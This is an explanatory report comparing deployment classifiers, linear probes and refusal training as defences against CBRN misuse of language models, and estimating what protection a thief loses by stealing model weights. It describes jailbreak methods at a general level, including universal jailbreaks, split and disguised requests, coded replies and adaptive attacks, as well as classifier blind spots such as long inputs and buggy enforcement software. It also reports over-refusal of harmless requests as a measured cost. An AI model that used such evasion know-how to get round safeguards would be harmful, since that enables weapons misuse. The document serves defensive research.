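# How much misuse protection deployment classifiers add to refusal training, and how much is lost when model weights are stolen

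## Which safeguards are in the weights and which are in the service around them

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their most capable language models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Customers' requests and the model's replies both pass through the company's software. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training to turn input text into useful output. Anyone with a copy of this file, the right hardware and a program to run it can use the model without going through the company.

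The hosts worry about misuse, above all that a model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. They guard against it in two main ways. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run separate detectors, known as deployment classifiers, that block harmful requests and replies. Customers encounter both safeguards and often cannot tell which one stopped an answer. If an intruder copies the weights from a company's servers and runs the model on rented machines, the copy keeps its refusal training, because that training is stored in the weights. The thief's requests never pass through the classifiers, which run separately on the company's servers.

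RAND, an American research organisation, warned in a report on securing model weights that theft would give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Any restraint that remains after a theft has to come from the weights themselves. The amount of protection lost therefore depends on how much the classifiers were supplying, which testers can measure by attacking the same model with and without them.

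### The layers one by one

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as configurations of one model, "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and blocks much work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those blocks in Mythos 5.1, which is available to vetted organisations. Because the weights are identical, any difference in the products' behaviour must come from the service around them.

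Unlike the other safeguards, refusal training changes the weights. Developers adjust the model after its initial training until it declines harmful requests by itself. A copy of the weights therefore refuses what the original refused, at least until whoever has the copy trains it to stop.

The system prompt is text that the host places before each conversation. It describes the product the model is part of and how the model should behave, and on Anthropic's website it includes safety instructions. The weights do not contain it. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so a thief could easily supply one, but has no reason to include the safety instructions.

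Input and output classifiers are separate models with their own weights. The input classifier checks what the customer sends, and the output classifier checks what the guarded model writes back. An intruder with enough access might copy the classifiers too, but that would not protect the stolen model. A classifier blocks nothing unless someone connects it to the conversation, and a thief who did so would be restricting his own use of the model.

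Linear probes are harder to classify. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes a text. In the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses a probe to screen all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a larger, separate classifier. On most interfaces, an older and less capable model then answers the requests that this system flags. A stolen model would produce the same activations on the thief's machine, but the thief would lack the probe that reads them and the software that acts on the probe's output. Even if a developer stored the probe in the same file as the weights, the thief would control the program that runs the file and could skip the probe.

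The remaining layers depend on the host knowing who its customers are and what they send. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes system safeguards, which stop users from eliciting harmful behaviour, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous users out altogether, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time. Account bans and customer vetting are access safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a stricter tier of protection introduced with Claude Opus 4, in which most of the maintenance work is monitoring. Slower, more accurate classifiers check stored traffic, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets for working attacks. When staff find an attack, they aim to retrain the real-time classifiers within days to weeks.

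A host can also loosen a safeguard after release. After the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic changed its biology classifier so that it would trigger on many fewer harmless requests. All of this is possible because every conversation runs through the company's servers. Conversations with a stolen copy do not, so the company cannot ban its users, read their traffic or send the copy a correction.

| Safeguard | Where it resides | Does copying the weights copy it? |
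| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Yes |
| System prompt | Text the host adds to each conversation | No |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate models on the host's servers | No |
| Linear probe | Small separate classifier attached to the running model | No, though the copy still produces the activations |
| Account bans and customer vetting | The host's customer records | No |
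| Traffic monitoring and later fixes | The host's logs, software and staff | No |

The AI Security Institute's principles do not cover protection against the theft of model weights, and Anthropic handles it under a separate security standard. That standard includes measures such as limits on how much data can leave the company's network and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions. Anthropic designed it to protect against attackers other than states.

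### Three configurations to compare

Theft removes five of the six safeguards, but how much protection is lost depends on how much each one contributes. If refusal training, the one that remains, stopped nearly every attack, a thief would gain little by escaping the other five. Testers measure the difference by running the same attacks against versions of a model with different safeguards, and three versions matter here.

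The guarded system is the refusal-trained model with its deployment classifiers, which is roughly what paying customers use. The refusal-only model is the same model without the classifiers, which is what a thief initially has. The helpful-only model is trained to be helpful but not to refuse. Developers keep it for internal work and do not offer it to customers, and it serves as the baseline for a model with no safeguards.

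The classifiers' contribution is the difference in successful attacks between the refusal-only model and the guarded system. Refusal training's contribution is the difference between the helpful-only model and the refusal-only model, and it is the only one of the two that remains after the weights are stolen. Neither comparison measures account bans or monitoring, which work over weeks and so don't affect the results of a test that sends each attack once.

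Company documents do not always distinguish these versions. In its system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one passage and "more permissive" ones in another. But Mythos 5.1 has had refusal training, and Anthropic tests a helpful-only variant separately. With its classifiers switched off, Mythos 5.1 is a refusal-only model in the sense used here.

### What counts as a successful attack

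A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content its safeguards were meant to block. It only has to overcome refusal training if the model has no other safeguard. When classifiers also screen inputs and outputs, both the jailbreak and the model's reply have to get past them, so an attack that works on the model alone can fail against the guarded system.

Most jailbreaks work on some questions and not on others. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works across a whole domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's classifiers of that name, requires such a strategy to bypass the safeguards reliably, to do so on the vast majority of questions in the domain, and to produce detailed, specific answers. The paper adds that a universal jailbreak in effect turns the model into a variant without any safeguards.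 A customer who finds one has the practical equivalent of a helpful-only model until the host notices.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a grader counts as having obtained harmful content. If testers send 200 attacks and the grader counts 10 harmful replies, the rate is 5 per cent. The rate depends on the attacks chosen, so two rates are comparable only when the attacks were the same or very similar. It also doesn't show how the successes are spread. If the 200 attempts were 20 strategies, each tried on the same ten questions, ten successes could mean that ten strategies got one answer each or that one strategy got all ten. The rate is 5 per cent in both cases, but the testers have found a universal jailbreak only in the second.

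A host could bring the attack success rate to zero by blocking everything, so testers also report the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. Refusal-trained models turn down some harmless requests even without classifiers, so it is often more useful to report how much the classifiers increase that rate. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to trigger on some requests that were probably harmless, and called this extra coverage a "safety margin".

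A yes-or-no judgement is too crude for grading whether a reply is harmful, because a jailbroken model may give an answer that is vague, garbled or half missing. Sharma and colleagues therefore use rubric grading, which scores a reply by how many key details it shares with answers from helpful-only models. They first put the forbidden question to the helpful-only models and have a language model list the key details that tend to recur in the answers. Another language model then checks the reply the attacker received against that list.

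As a harmless example, suppose the question is how to bake a sourdough loaf, and the helpful-only answer contains 12 details, such as the type of flour, the ratio of water to flour, the amount of salt and the oven temperature. An attack on the guarded system that produces a rambling text with 6 of the 12 meets the 50 per cent threshold and counts as a success, even if the oven temperature is missing and the loaf would come out raw.

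In the paper's bug bounty, a contest that paid outsiders for working attacks, the threshold for success was half of the average score of helpful-only answers, which could be less than half of the list. If helpful-only answers contained only 8 of the 12 details on average, 4 would be enough. In their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues required coverage of only 25 per cent of the topics in helpful-only answers, but the reply also had to include at least two distinct harmful topics and pass a check that it answered the original question. Success rates from the bug bounty and the automated tests are not directly comparable because they use different definitions of success.

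The paper acknowledges that rubrics also sometimes fail to separate general knowledge from instructions a person could act on. A long reply full of textbook chemistry can earn points. A contestant who gets feedback from a grader also has an advantage that a real attacker lacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, points out that a bad actor could check an answer only by trying to follow it.

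### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

A single harmful answer embarrasses the model's host, but it may only repeat a fact from a reference book. Anthropic says its stricter protections are not meant to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts such as a chemical formula. They are aimed at individuals or groups with a basic technical education, who Anthropic says would have to carry out processes that require knowledge and skill, fail easily and often contain one or more bottleneck steps. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that such people would need help with dozens of queries over weeks, if not months.

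Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why breadth matters so much. In it, a project succeeds only if every step does. At each step a person succeeds 95 per cent of the time with an answer as detailed as a helpful-only model's, 50 per cent of the time with half the detail, and 5 per cent of the time with less. With a universal jailbreak that gives full detail throughout, the chance of finishing a ten-step project is about 60 per cent (0.95^10). It falls to about 3 per cent with full answers to nine questions and nothing on the tenth, and to about two in a trillion with a full answer to just one question. Ten answers at half the full detail, each of which would pass a 50 per cent rubric threshold, give about one chance in a thousand.

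The paper presents the model as an illustration, and its assumptions favour the defence. It treats the steps as independent, whereas a real person who got stuck could ask follow-up questions or look elsewhere. The result also depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. If a textbook would get the person through the missing tenth step half the time, nine answers out of ten would give about a 32 per cent chance of success. That change would make the enormous ratios much smaller without reversing the direction of the argument.

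The focus is also practical, because a test that failed a system for a single leaked answer would fail every system and could not be used to distinguish strong ones from weak ones. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 post on access to Fable and Mythos that it suspects no company can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones.

Anthropic concedes that this focus leaves a gap, because someone might get a usable plan from the model in a short session and then carry it out over months without further help. The company left such cases out of its main analysis because it thinks a person with months to spend would gain far more from sustained advice, but it does not claim to be confident about this. Sustained advice is also easier for the host to detect, since a customer who must come back dozens of times gives it more chances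 to notice misuse. A thief with a stolen copy can ask the same questions for as long as the project takes without being monitored.

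## How input, output and exchange classifiers work

Most deployment classifiers, which a thief would not get by stealing the model's weights, are language models themselves. Developers train them in much the same way as the model they protect. Anthropic has published two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described systems with some of the same parts.

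### From written rules to a trained classifier

The first generation of classifiers starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary English for what to block and what to allow. In the version that Sharma and colleagues published for chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and producing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The much longer harmless list includes school chemistry, cooking and common medicines. It also includes requests that are harmful in other ways, such as making a fake ID, because Anthropic wanted these classifiers to catch only chemical weapons.

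Anthropic turned the rules into training examples by having a helpful-only model write questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Even a helpful-only model occasionally refuses, so another language model filtered out the refusals to keep them from being mislabelled as harmful answers.

The next step, augmentation, produces altered copies of the examples. Anthropic translated and paraphrased them, put different system prompts in front of them and wrapped them in known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Each copy keeps the original's label, so the classifier learns to recognize the same content in different forms. Robustness generally improved with more kinds of alteration, more training data and larger classifiers.

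Anthropic also tried automated red teaming, in which a helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and generates new attacks for the training set. The extra attacks improved the prototype that outsiders tested in the bug bounty. But Sharma and colleagues left them out of the later system, whose compute overhead they reported, because the supposedly benign examples from this process were too close to the harmful categories and made the training data noisy.

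Anthropic then fine-tuned existing language models, training them further on this data. For the later system, it started with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, that had not yet been trained to be helpful and harmless. Starting with the finished Haiku produced worse classifiers. Sharma and colleagues suspect that refusal training gives a model a broad idea of harm, which might include any discussion of explosives, and that this interferes with learning a narrower one.

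### Scoring a reply token by token

The input classifier receives the customer's text inside a template that describes the task, and classifies the dialogue as harmful or not by predicting the next words. Customers see replies appear one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and would have to wait if the host checked only complete replies. Anthropic therefore added a small layer to the output classifier that estimates after every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful.

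For a reply of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises this loss:

Loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1, …, T

pₖ is the classifier's estimate, after the first k tokens, of the probability that the reply is harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −log pₖ for a harmful reply and −log(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than an uncertain one. The next-token loss, which is the ordinary loss for training language models, limits how far the classifier drifts from what it had already learned about language, and λ sets the strength of that limit.

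Because the sum covers every position, the classifier learns to judge unfinished replies, and the host can act on its estimate at any point. For example, if a reply would run to 600 tokens and the estimate passes the blocking threshold at the 150th, the host stops the reply there and the customer never receives the other 450.

The host cannot undo a decision to stop a reply, so a brief spike in the classifier's estimate ends the reply just as a sustained high estimate would. To reflect this, Sharma and colleagues gradually changed the meaning of pₖ during training, from the estimate at token k alone to the highest estimate at any token up to k. They made the change gradually because a classifier trained on the highest estimate learns only from the top-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

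An output classifier that can identify a complete harmful reply might still block it too late, after the useful part has reached the user. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. Where the classifier had blocked a reply, they cut it off at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold and had a language model judge what was left. The model judged 117 of the shortened replies harmful, or 1.17 per cent of all attempts.

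The threshold also determines how much harmless traffic the system blocks. The bug-bounty prototype, which Anthropic tuned for robustness, blocked about 44 per cent of traffic on the company's website. For the later system, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. Those limits allowed the system to block at most 5 per cent of single-turn queries from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and to raise the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations by at most half a percentage point.

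Under limits like these, adding examples from the harmless list to the training data also helps to stop attacks. It improved robustness by more than 40 per cent. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons needs a higher threshold to stay within the limits, which lets more attacks through. The later system still made some of these mistakes, blocking 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

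### Judging the reply together with the request

In the first generation of classifiers, the input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier checked only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that exploited this split. Some broke the request into pieces and scattered them through harmless material. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless unless read with the request.

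Such tricks also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but only 32 per cent under one attack of this general kind and 49 per cent under another. The gap between these two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that do less damage to the answers.

Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request that prompted it. It checks the request first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it. A coded answer is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code. The existing input classifier worked as an exchange classifier without modification. Human attackers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as before, but the classifiers needed 50 per cent more compute, because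 a model the size of Haiku now had to process replies that a smaller one had handled before.

### Saving the expensive classifier for suspicious traffic

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so most of this money was spent on conversations that did not need a close look. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate, more expensive classifier. The first classifier can have a low threshold for flagging because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The threshold has to be low because the second classifier never receives an attack that the first one misses.

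The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. The average exchange therefore needed about 0.43 times the compute of a second-stage check (0.33 for the first stage plus 0.10 for the second). The single exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole two-stage system, but much of that difference came from newer models and better engineering. The updated second-stage classifier alone used only a third as much compute as the single exchange classifier. The first stage accounted for about 77 per cent of the remaining compute, so it offered the most room for further savings.

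The final design puts a linear probe there. The guarded model computes activations for every token anyway, and the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = W · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations from every layer of the model at token t, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The result is a raw score called a logit, and a logit above zero means the estimated probability of harm is above 50%. For an example model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

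A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the researchers smooth the scores. In training they average the last 16 scores. In deployment they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it only requires storing one number.

The training labels cause a harder problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must give a score at every token. Imagine two exchanges that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other does not. An ordinary loss would push the estimate for that opening towards 50 per cent, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply the loss at each token by a weight:

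wₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / Σ exp(s / τ), with the sum taken over all scored tokens

Here sₜ is the smoothed score, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. If an exchange had only three scored tokens, with scores of −4, −4 and +4, the last would get 99.9 per cent of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which suits a system in which one flag can end the reply.

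To see which of these choices mattered, the researchers tested variants of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers. The probe did worst without smoothing or weighting, better with either and best with both. Averaging over many more or many fewer than 16 tokens made it worse, and so did reading fewer layers. With all layers, the probe missed about 1.4 per cent of the attacks. That was nearly as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Because the test used recorded attacks, it doesn't measure how well the probe would detect attacks from people who adapt to it.

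The probe and the external classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so a combination catches more than either does alone. In the production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, an exchange that reaches the second stage gets this score:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives +3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. The classifier's score partly offsets the probe's evidence of misuse, and whether the host blocks the exchange depends on the threshold.

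Anthropic ran this system on Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05 per cent of all exchanges. If the system had refused every exchange the probe flagged, there would have been about 110 times as many refusals.

### What the checks cost

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the first generation of classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. They used Anthropic's list prices and 1,000 real exchanges, in which the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average reply 607. Inputs therefore made up about 97 per cent of the text the classifiers processed. A probe avoids nearly all of this cost because the guarded model processes the input anyway.

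Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, taking their own version of the first generation as 100:

| Design | Relative cost of the classifiers | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

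The production system therefore uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the single exchange classifier does. Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly 1 per cent of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a guarded model that uses less compute, because the second-stage classifier uses the same amount whichever model it guards.

The improvement in the refusal rate is less clear. The new rate of 0.05 per cent is about a third lower than the 0.073 per cent in the table, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop by comparing the new rate with the 0.38 per cent it reported in 2025, but that older figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and a different set of classifiers.

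### OpenAI's topic filter and Google DeepMind's probes

OpenAI was already using a two-stage system in July 2025. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards around a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. A fast classifier first flags content that concerns biology. A second model, which reasons before it answers, then places the reply in a written taxonomy of biological threats, and that classification determines whether the user may see the reply. The system checks the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final reply. Cunningham and colleagues note that the system card for GPT-5 describes the same kind of first stage.

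OpenAI's first stage sorts by topic, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of misuse. OpenAI's would send a student's question about cell division on to a monitor that uses more compute, but Anthropic's probe would normally clear it without a second check. A topic is probably easier to recognise than a jailbreak, and sorting by topic means that an attacker who sounds innocent while plainly discussing biology still gets the second check. But it uses more compute when much of the ordinary traffic is on the sensitive topic, as it would be in cybersecurity, because so many customers use these models to write software.

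Google DeepMind uses probes in production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that read only the user's input. Their main difficulty was long inputs. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole input, so a harmful request of 200 tokens in an input of 900,000 makes up only 0.02 per cent of the tokens averaged. In tests, a probe of this kind missed 99 per cent of attacks placed in very long inputs. The design they selected uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed only 3 per cent of these attacks, but it flagged 1.2 per cent of long harmless inputs, up from 0.5 per cent. Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked but cost 22 times as much. Anthropic tested its probe variants only on inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, so its results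 do not cover very long inputs.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model, as the second stage. The cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the difference in errors could be due to chance.

When Google DeepMind had a language model disguise harmful requests, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them, while Flash missed 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations. The DeepMind result is a reason not to assume that reading activations makes a classifier robust, though it may not carry over to Anthropic's probe, which also covers the reply and looks for a different kind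 of harm.

The designs have changed little in more recent products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the overall approach as similar to that for earlier models in the series, with new cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 again place a probe in front of a larger classifier.

### What the operator has to run

An external classifier is a model with its own weights, whereas a probe works only on the guarded model's activations. The probe in the 46-layer example is a list of about 188,000 numbers. The operator's software has to use them to calculate a score, compare it with a threshold and stop the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in this software could act as effective jailbreaks, even if the classifiers were perfect. Someone running a stolen copy of the model can leave the software out.

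OpenAI lists security controls against theft among its safeguards for ChatGPT agent, and specifically mentions theft of a helpful-only version. Cunningham and colleagues suggest future work on training the guarded model itself to resist requests to disguise its answers. Because that protection would be in the weights, a stolen copy would initially have it.

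## Controlled comparisons of the same attacks with and without classifiers

In 2025 Sharma and colleagues published two comparisons of the same attacks with and without deployment classifiers. Attacks on the refusal-only model succeeded about 14 per cent of the time in one comparison and 86 per cent in the other. The classifiers brought the rate below 5 per cent in both. Applying either refusal-only rate to a stolen copy would first require knowing why the two differ so much.

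### Prompts written for a guarded system

The first comparison reused prompts from Anthropic's bug bounty, in which outsiders tried to get a classifier-guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10 per cent of the prompts against the model in four configurations, using the bounty's threshold for success.

About 16 per cent of the prompts got a harmful answer from the helpful-only model, and about 14 per cent did from the refusal-only model. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent. The input classifier accounts for most of the fall, but it screened the prompts first. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed, and might have caught many of the others if it had worked alone.

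The 16 per cent is surprisingly low for a model that should answer nearly everything. Sharma and colleagues think this is because red teamers changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. A red teamer facing a guarded system might soften a question until it sounds innocent. The helpful-only model will answer the softened question, but the grader scores the answer against a list of details for the original question. In the sourdough example, someone who asks how people use flour gets an answer that contains few of the 12 details.

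If that explanation is right, most of the prompts that failed on the helpful-only model failed because they asked for the wrong thing. The explanation may also account for why refusal training made so little difference, since a question that seems innocent enough to pass a classifier will often not trigger a refusal either.

This makes 14 per cent a poor guide to how well a stolen model would resist misuse. A thief has no classifiers to get past, so has no need to soften questions. According to Sharma and colleagues, some well-known universal jailbreaks work on models without classifiers even when the request stays openly harmful, and none of the successful attacks in the bounty used them. People attacking the refusal-only model would probably have used these jailbreaks and succeeded more often.

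Sharma and colleagues also ran the prompts against improved classifiers for the same CBRN domain, and even fewer succeeded. But the red teamers had written their prompts for the older classifiers and not yet looked for weaknesses in the new ones.

### Attacks selected because they work

For the second comparison, Sharma and colleagues generated attacks automatically. They started with ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them with combinations of published jailbreak techniques, techniques Anthropic's red teamers had found, and text changes such as translation. They then removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, and prompts whose answers no longer resembled the answer to the original question. Softened questions like those in the bounty sample would mostly have failed these checks.

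The success rate on a helpful-only model was close to 100 per cent by construction. Against the refusal-only model, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86 per cent of the attacks succeeded, so refusal training stopped about one in seven. With input and output classifiers added, 4.4 per cent succeeded. No single way of altering the prompts got answers to all ten questions, so the test found no universal jailbreak.

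The 86 per cent success rate is closer to what a thief would find, but it is not the chance that an ordinary user's first attempt would work, because the test set included many of the most effective attacks known at the time. A thief who knew none of those attacks would get more refusals at first, but could keep trying or look for a published attack.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on the size of the test. The paper describes 5,681 held-out attempts, which used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data, while Sharma and colleagues report 10,000 prompts in the announcement. The paper's test of how early the output classifier stops a reply also used 10,000 attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7 per cent. The remaining 3.3 per cent is lower than the 4.4 per cent success rate in the announcement, so the two percentages must come from different sets of attacks or count different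 things.

The discrepancy has little effect on the result. The sampling error on a rate of 4.4 per cent is about 0.5 percentage points either way with 5,681 attempts and about 0.4 with 10,000. A larger source of uncertainty is that all the attempts use the same ten questions and recombine a limited set of techniques, so they provide much less evidence than thousands of independent attacks would.

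The test may also overstate the classifiers' protection, because the jailbreak dataset that Sharma and colleagues used to set the blocking thresholds appears to include the held-out attempts. They had only two thresholds to adjust, so the effect is probably small. A more important limitation is that they fixed the attacks in advance. Some were designed to get past classifiers, but none could change in response to what these classifiers blocked, whereas a human attacker would adapt.

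The second comparison also shows that the type of classifier matters. Sharma and colleagues tested three classifiers made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for harmful content, one of them with 32 worked examples. Although Anthropic built the trained classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, they stopped more attacks than any of the prompted ones and refused less harmless traffic. They also cost less to run.

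| | Bounty prompts | Generated chemical-weapons attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a helpful-only model | About 16% | Close to 100%, because of the filtering |
| Success on the refusal-only model | About 14% | 86% |
| Success on the guarded system | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Detail needed for a success | Half the score of a typical helpful-only answer | A quarter of the topics in helpful-only answers, plus further checks |
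| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

The second comparison had a lower pass mark, so the 4.4 per cent may include answers that would have failed under the first grader. But the grading rules probably explain little of the gap between 14 and 86 per cent, because filtering alone raised the helpful-only rate from 16 per cent to nearly 100.

### What the classifiers refused by mistake

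The 0.5 per cent success rate came from the bug-bounty prototype, which refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a commercial product. The prototype still did far better than random blocking, which at the same refusal rate would have cut the success rate from 14 per cent to only about 8 per cent.

The improved CBRN classifiers had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 per cent on the same kind of traffic and let through fewer of the recorded attacks than the prototype did. This suggests that most of the prototype's false positives were unnecessary, at least for stopping existing attacks.

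The chemical-weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. Classifiers can only add to the model's own refusals, so the true increase cannot be negative. The result is better read as a small drawback of uncertain size than as evidence of no drawback.

An average over all traffic also hides how much more often some users are refused. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6 per cent of them on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 per cent, nearly doubling the number of refusals.

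### The combination that neither comparison tested

Neither comparison includes classifiers around a helpful-only model. Classifiers and refusal training may stop the same attacks, so without that test we can't tell how much refusal training contributes to the guarded system.

In the second comparison, refusal training stopped about 14 of every 100 attacks that worked on a helpful-only model. The published figures don't show how many of those 14 the classifiers would have caught on their own. If they would have caught all 14, classifiers around a helpful-only model would let through 4.4 per cent of attacks, the same as the complete system, and refusal training would add nothing. If they would have missed all 14, they would let through 18.4 per cent, and adding refusal training would stop three-quarters of those. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.5 to 2.5 per cent for the bounty prompts.

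These ranges assume that refusal training affects only whether the model answers an attack. But it may also make the model's answers vaguer or more cautious, which could make them easier or harder for a classifier to recognise.

A company would need the missing figure to decide how much effort to spend on refusal training for a product that already has classifiers. The figure matters less for theft, because Sharma and colleagues tested both the system with classifiers and the model with only refusal training, which is what a thief gets. If the thief then trains the model to stop refusing, the system with classifiers should be compared with the helpful-only model, which Sharma and colleagues tested on the bounty prompts.

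In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran a partial substitute for the missing test. They put the same guard model, a general-purpose deployment classifier, around two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. The guard model had 8 billion weights and checked both prompts and replies. Llama-2-7B refuses much more readily than Vicuna-7B, whose refusal training is fairly weak. The researchers used an automated search to produce attacks on 100 harmful requests and ran it three times for each combination.

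| Share of attacks that succeeded | Without the guard model | With the guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (weaker refusal training) | 74% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B (stronger refusal training) | 14.7% | 1.3% |

Without the guard model, attacks succeeded about five times as often on Vicuna as on Llama-2. With it, they succeeded only about twice as often, as one would expect if refusal training and the guard model stop many of the same attacks. But with the guard model there were only 9 and 4 successes out of 300 attempts, too few to be sure of any difference. The two models also differ in more than their refusal training, and the search produced different attacks for each combination. Nor is Vicuna a helpful-only model, since it gave harmful answers to only 7 per cent of the harmful requests when they were undisguised.

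Llama-2's stronger refusal training also made it refuse more harmless requests. Without the guard model, it refused half of the harmless requests that the researchers had matched to the harmful ones, compared with 8 per cent for Vicuna. Adding the guard model to Vicuna raised its rate to 26 per cent. Despite its weaker refusal training, Vicuna with the guard model stopped more attacks than Llama-2 alone and refused fewer harmless requests.

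### How far the gain depends on the attack

The fall from 74 to 3 per cent is almost as large as the one in Anthropic's second comparison. The guard model helped much less when Alotaibi and Ahmed used another kind of attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests. These attacks succeeded 22 per cent of the time on Vicuna alone and 19 per cent with the guard model. The guard model classified the first kind of prompt as a jailbreak attempt but many of the rewritten requests as harmless.

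The second attack tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts as the first. The smaller search probably explains why the attack did worse against the unguarded model, but it cannot explain why the attack did six times better against the guarded one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also replayed a fixed set of 800 prompts from the first kind of attack, most of them developed against other safeguards or none. Of these, 73.5 per cent succeeded against Vicuna alone and 1.4 per cent succeeded with the guard model added. The measured success rate against one guard model therefore ranged from 1.4 per cent for replayed prompts, through 3 per cent when the search could adapt to the guard model, to 19 per cent for a different method. Anthropic's second comparison also used a fixed set of attacks, though a more varied one, so a determined attacker might succeed considerably more often than 4.4 per cent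 of the time.

The results for linear probes were worse. One probe blocked 89 of 100 undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna but none of the 300 attacks that the search had adapted to it. This shows that tests on undisguised requests reveal little about performance under attack. The result does not directly apply to Anthropic's system, which pairs a probe with a larger classifier.

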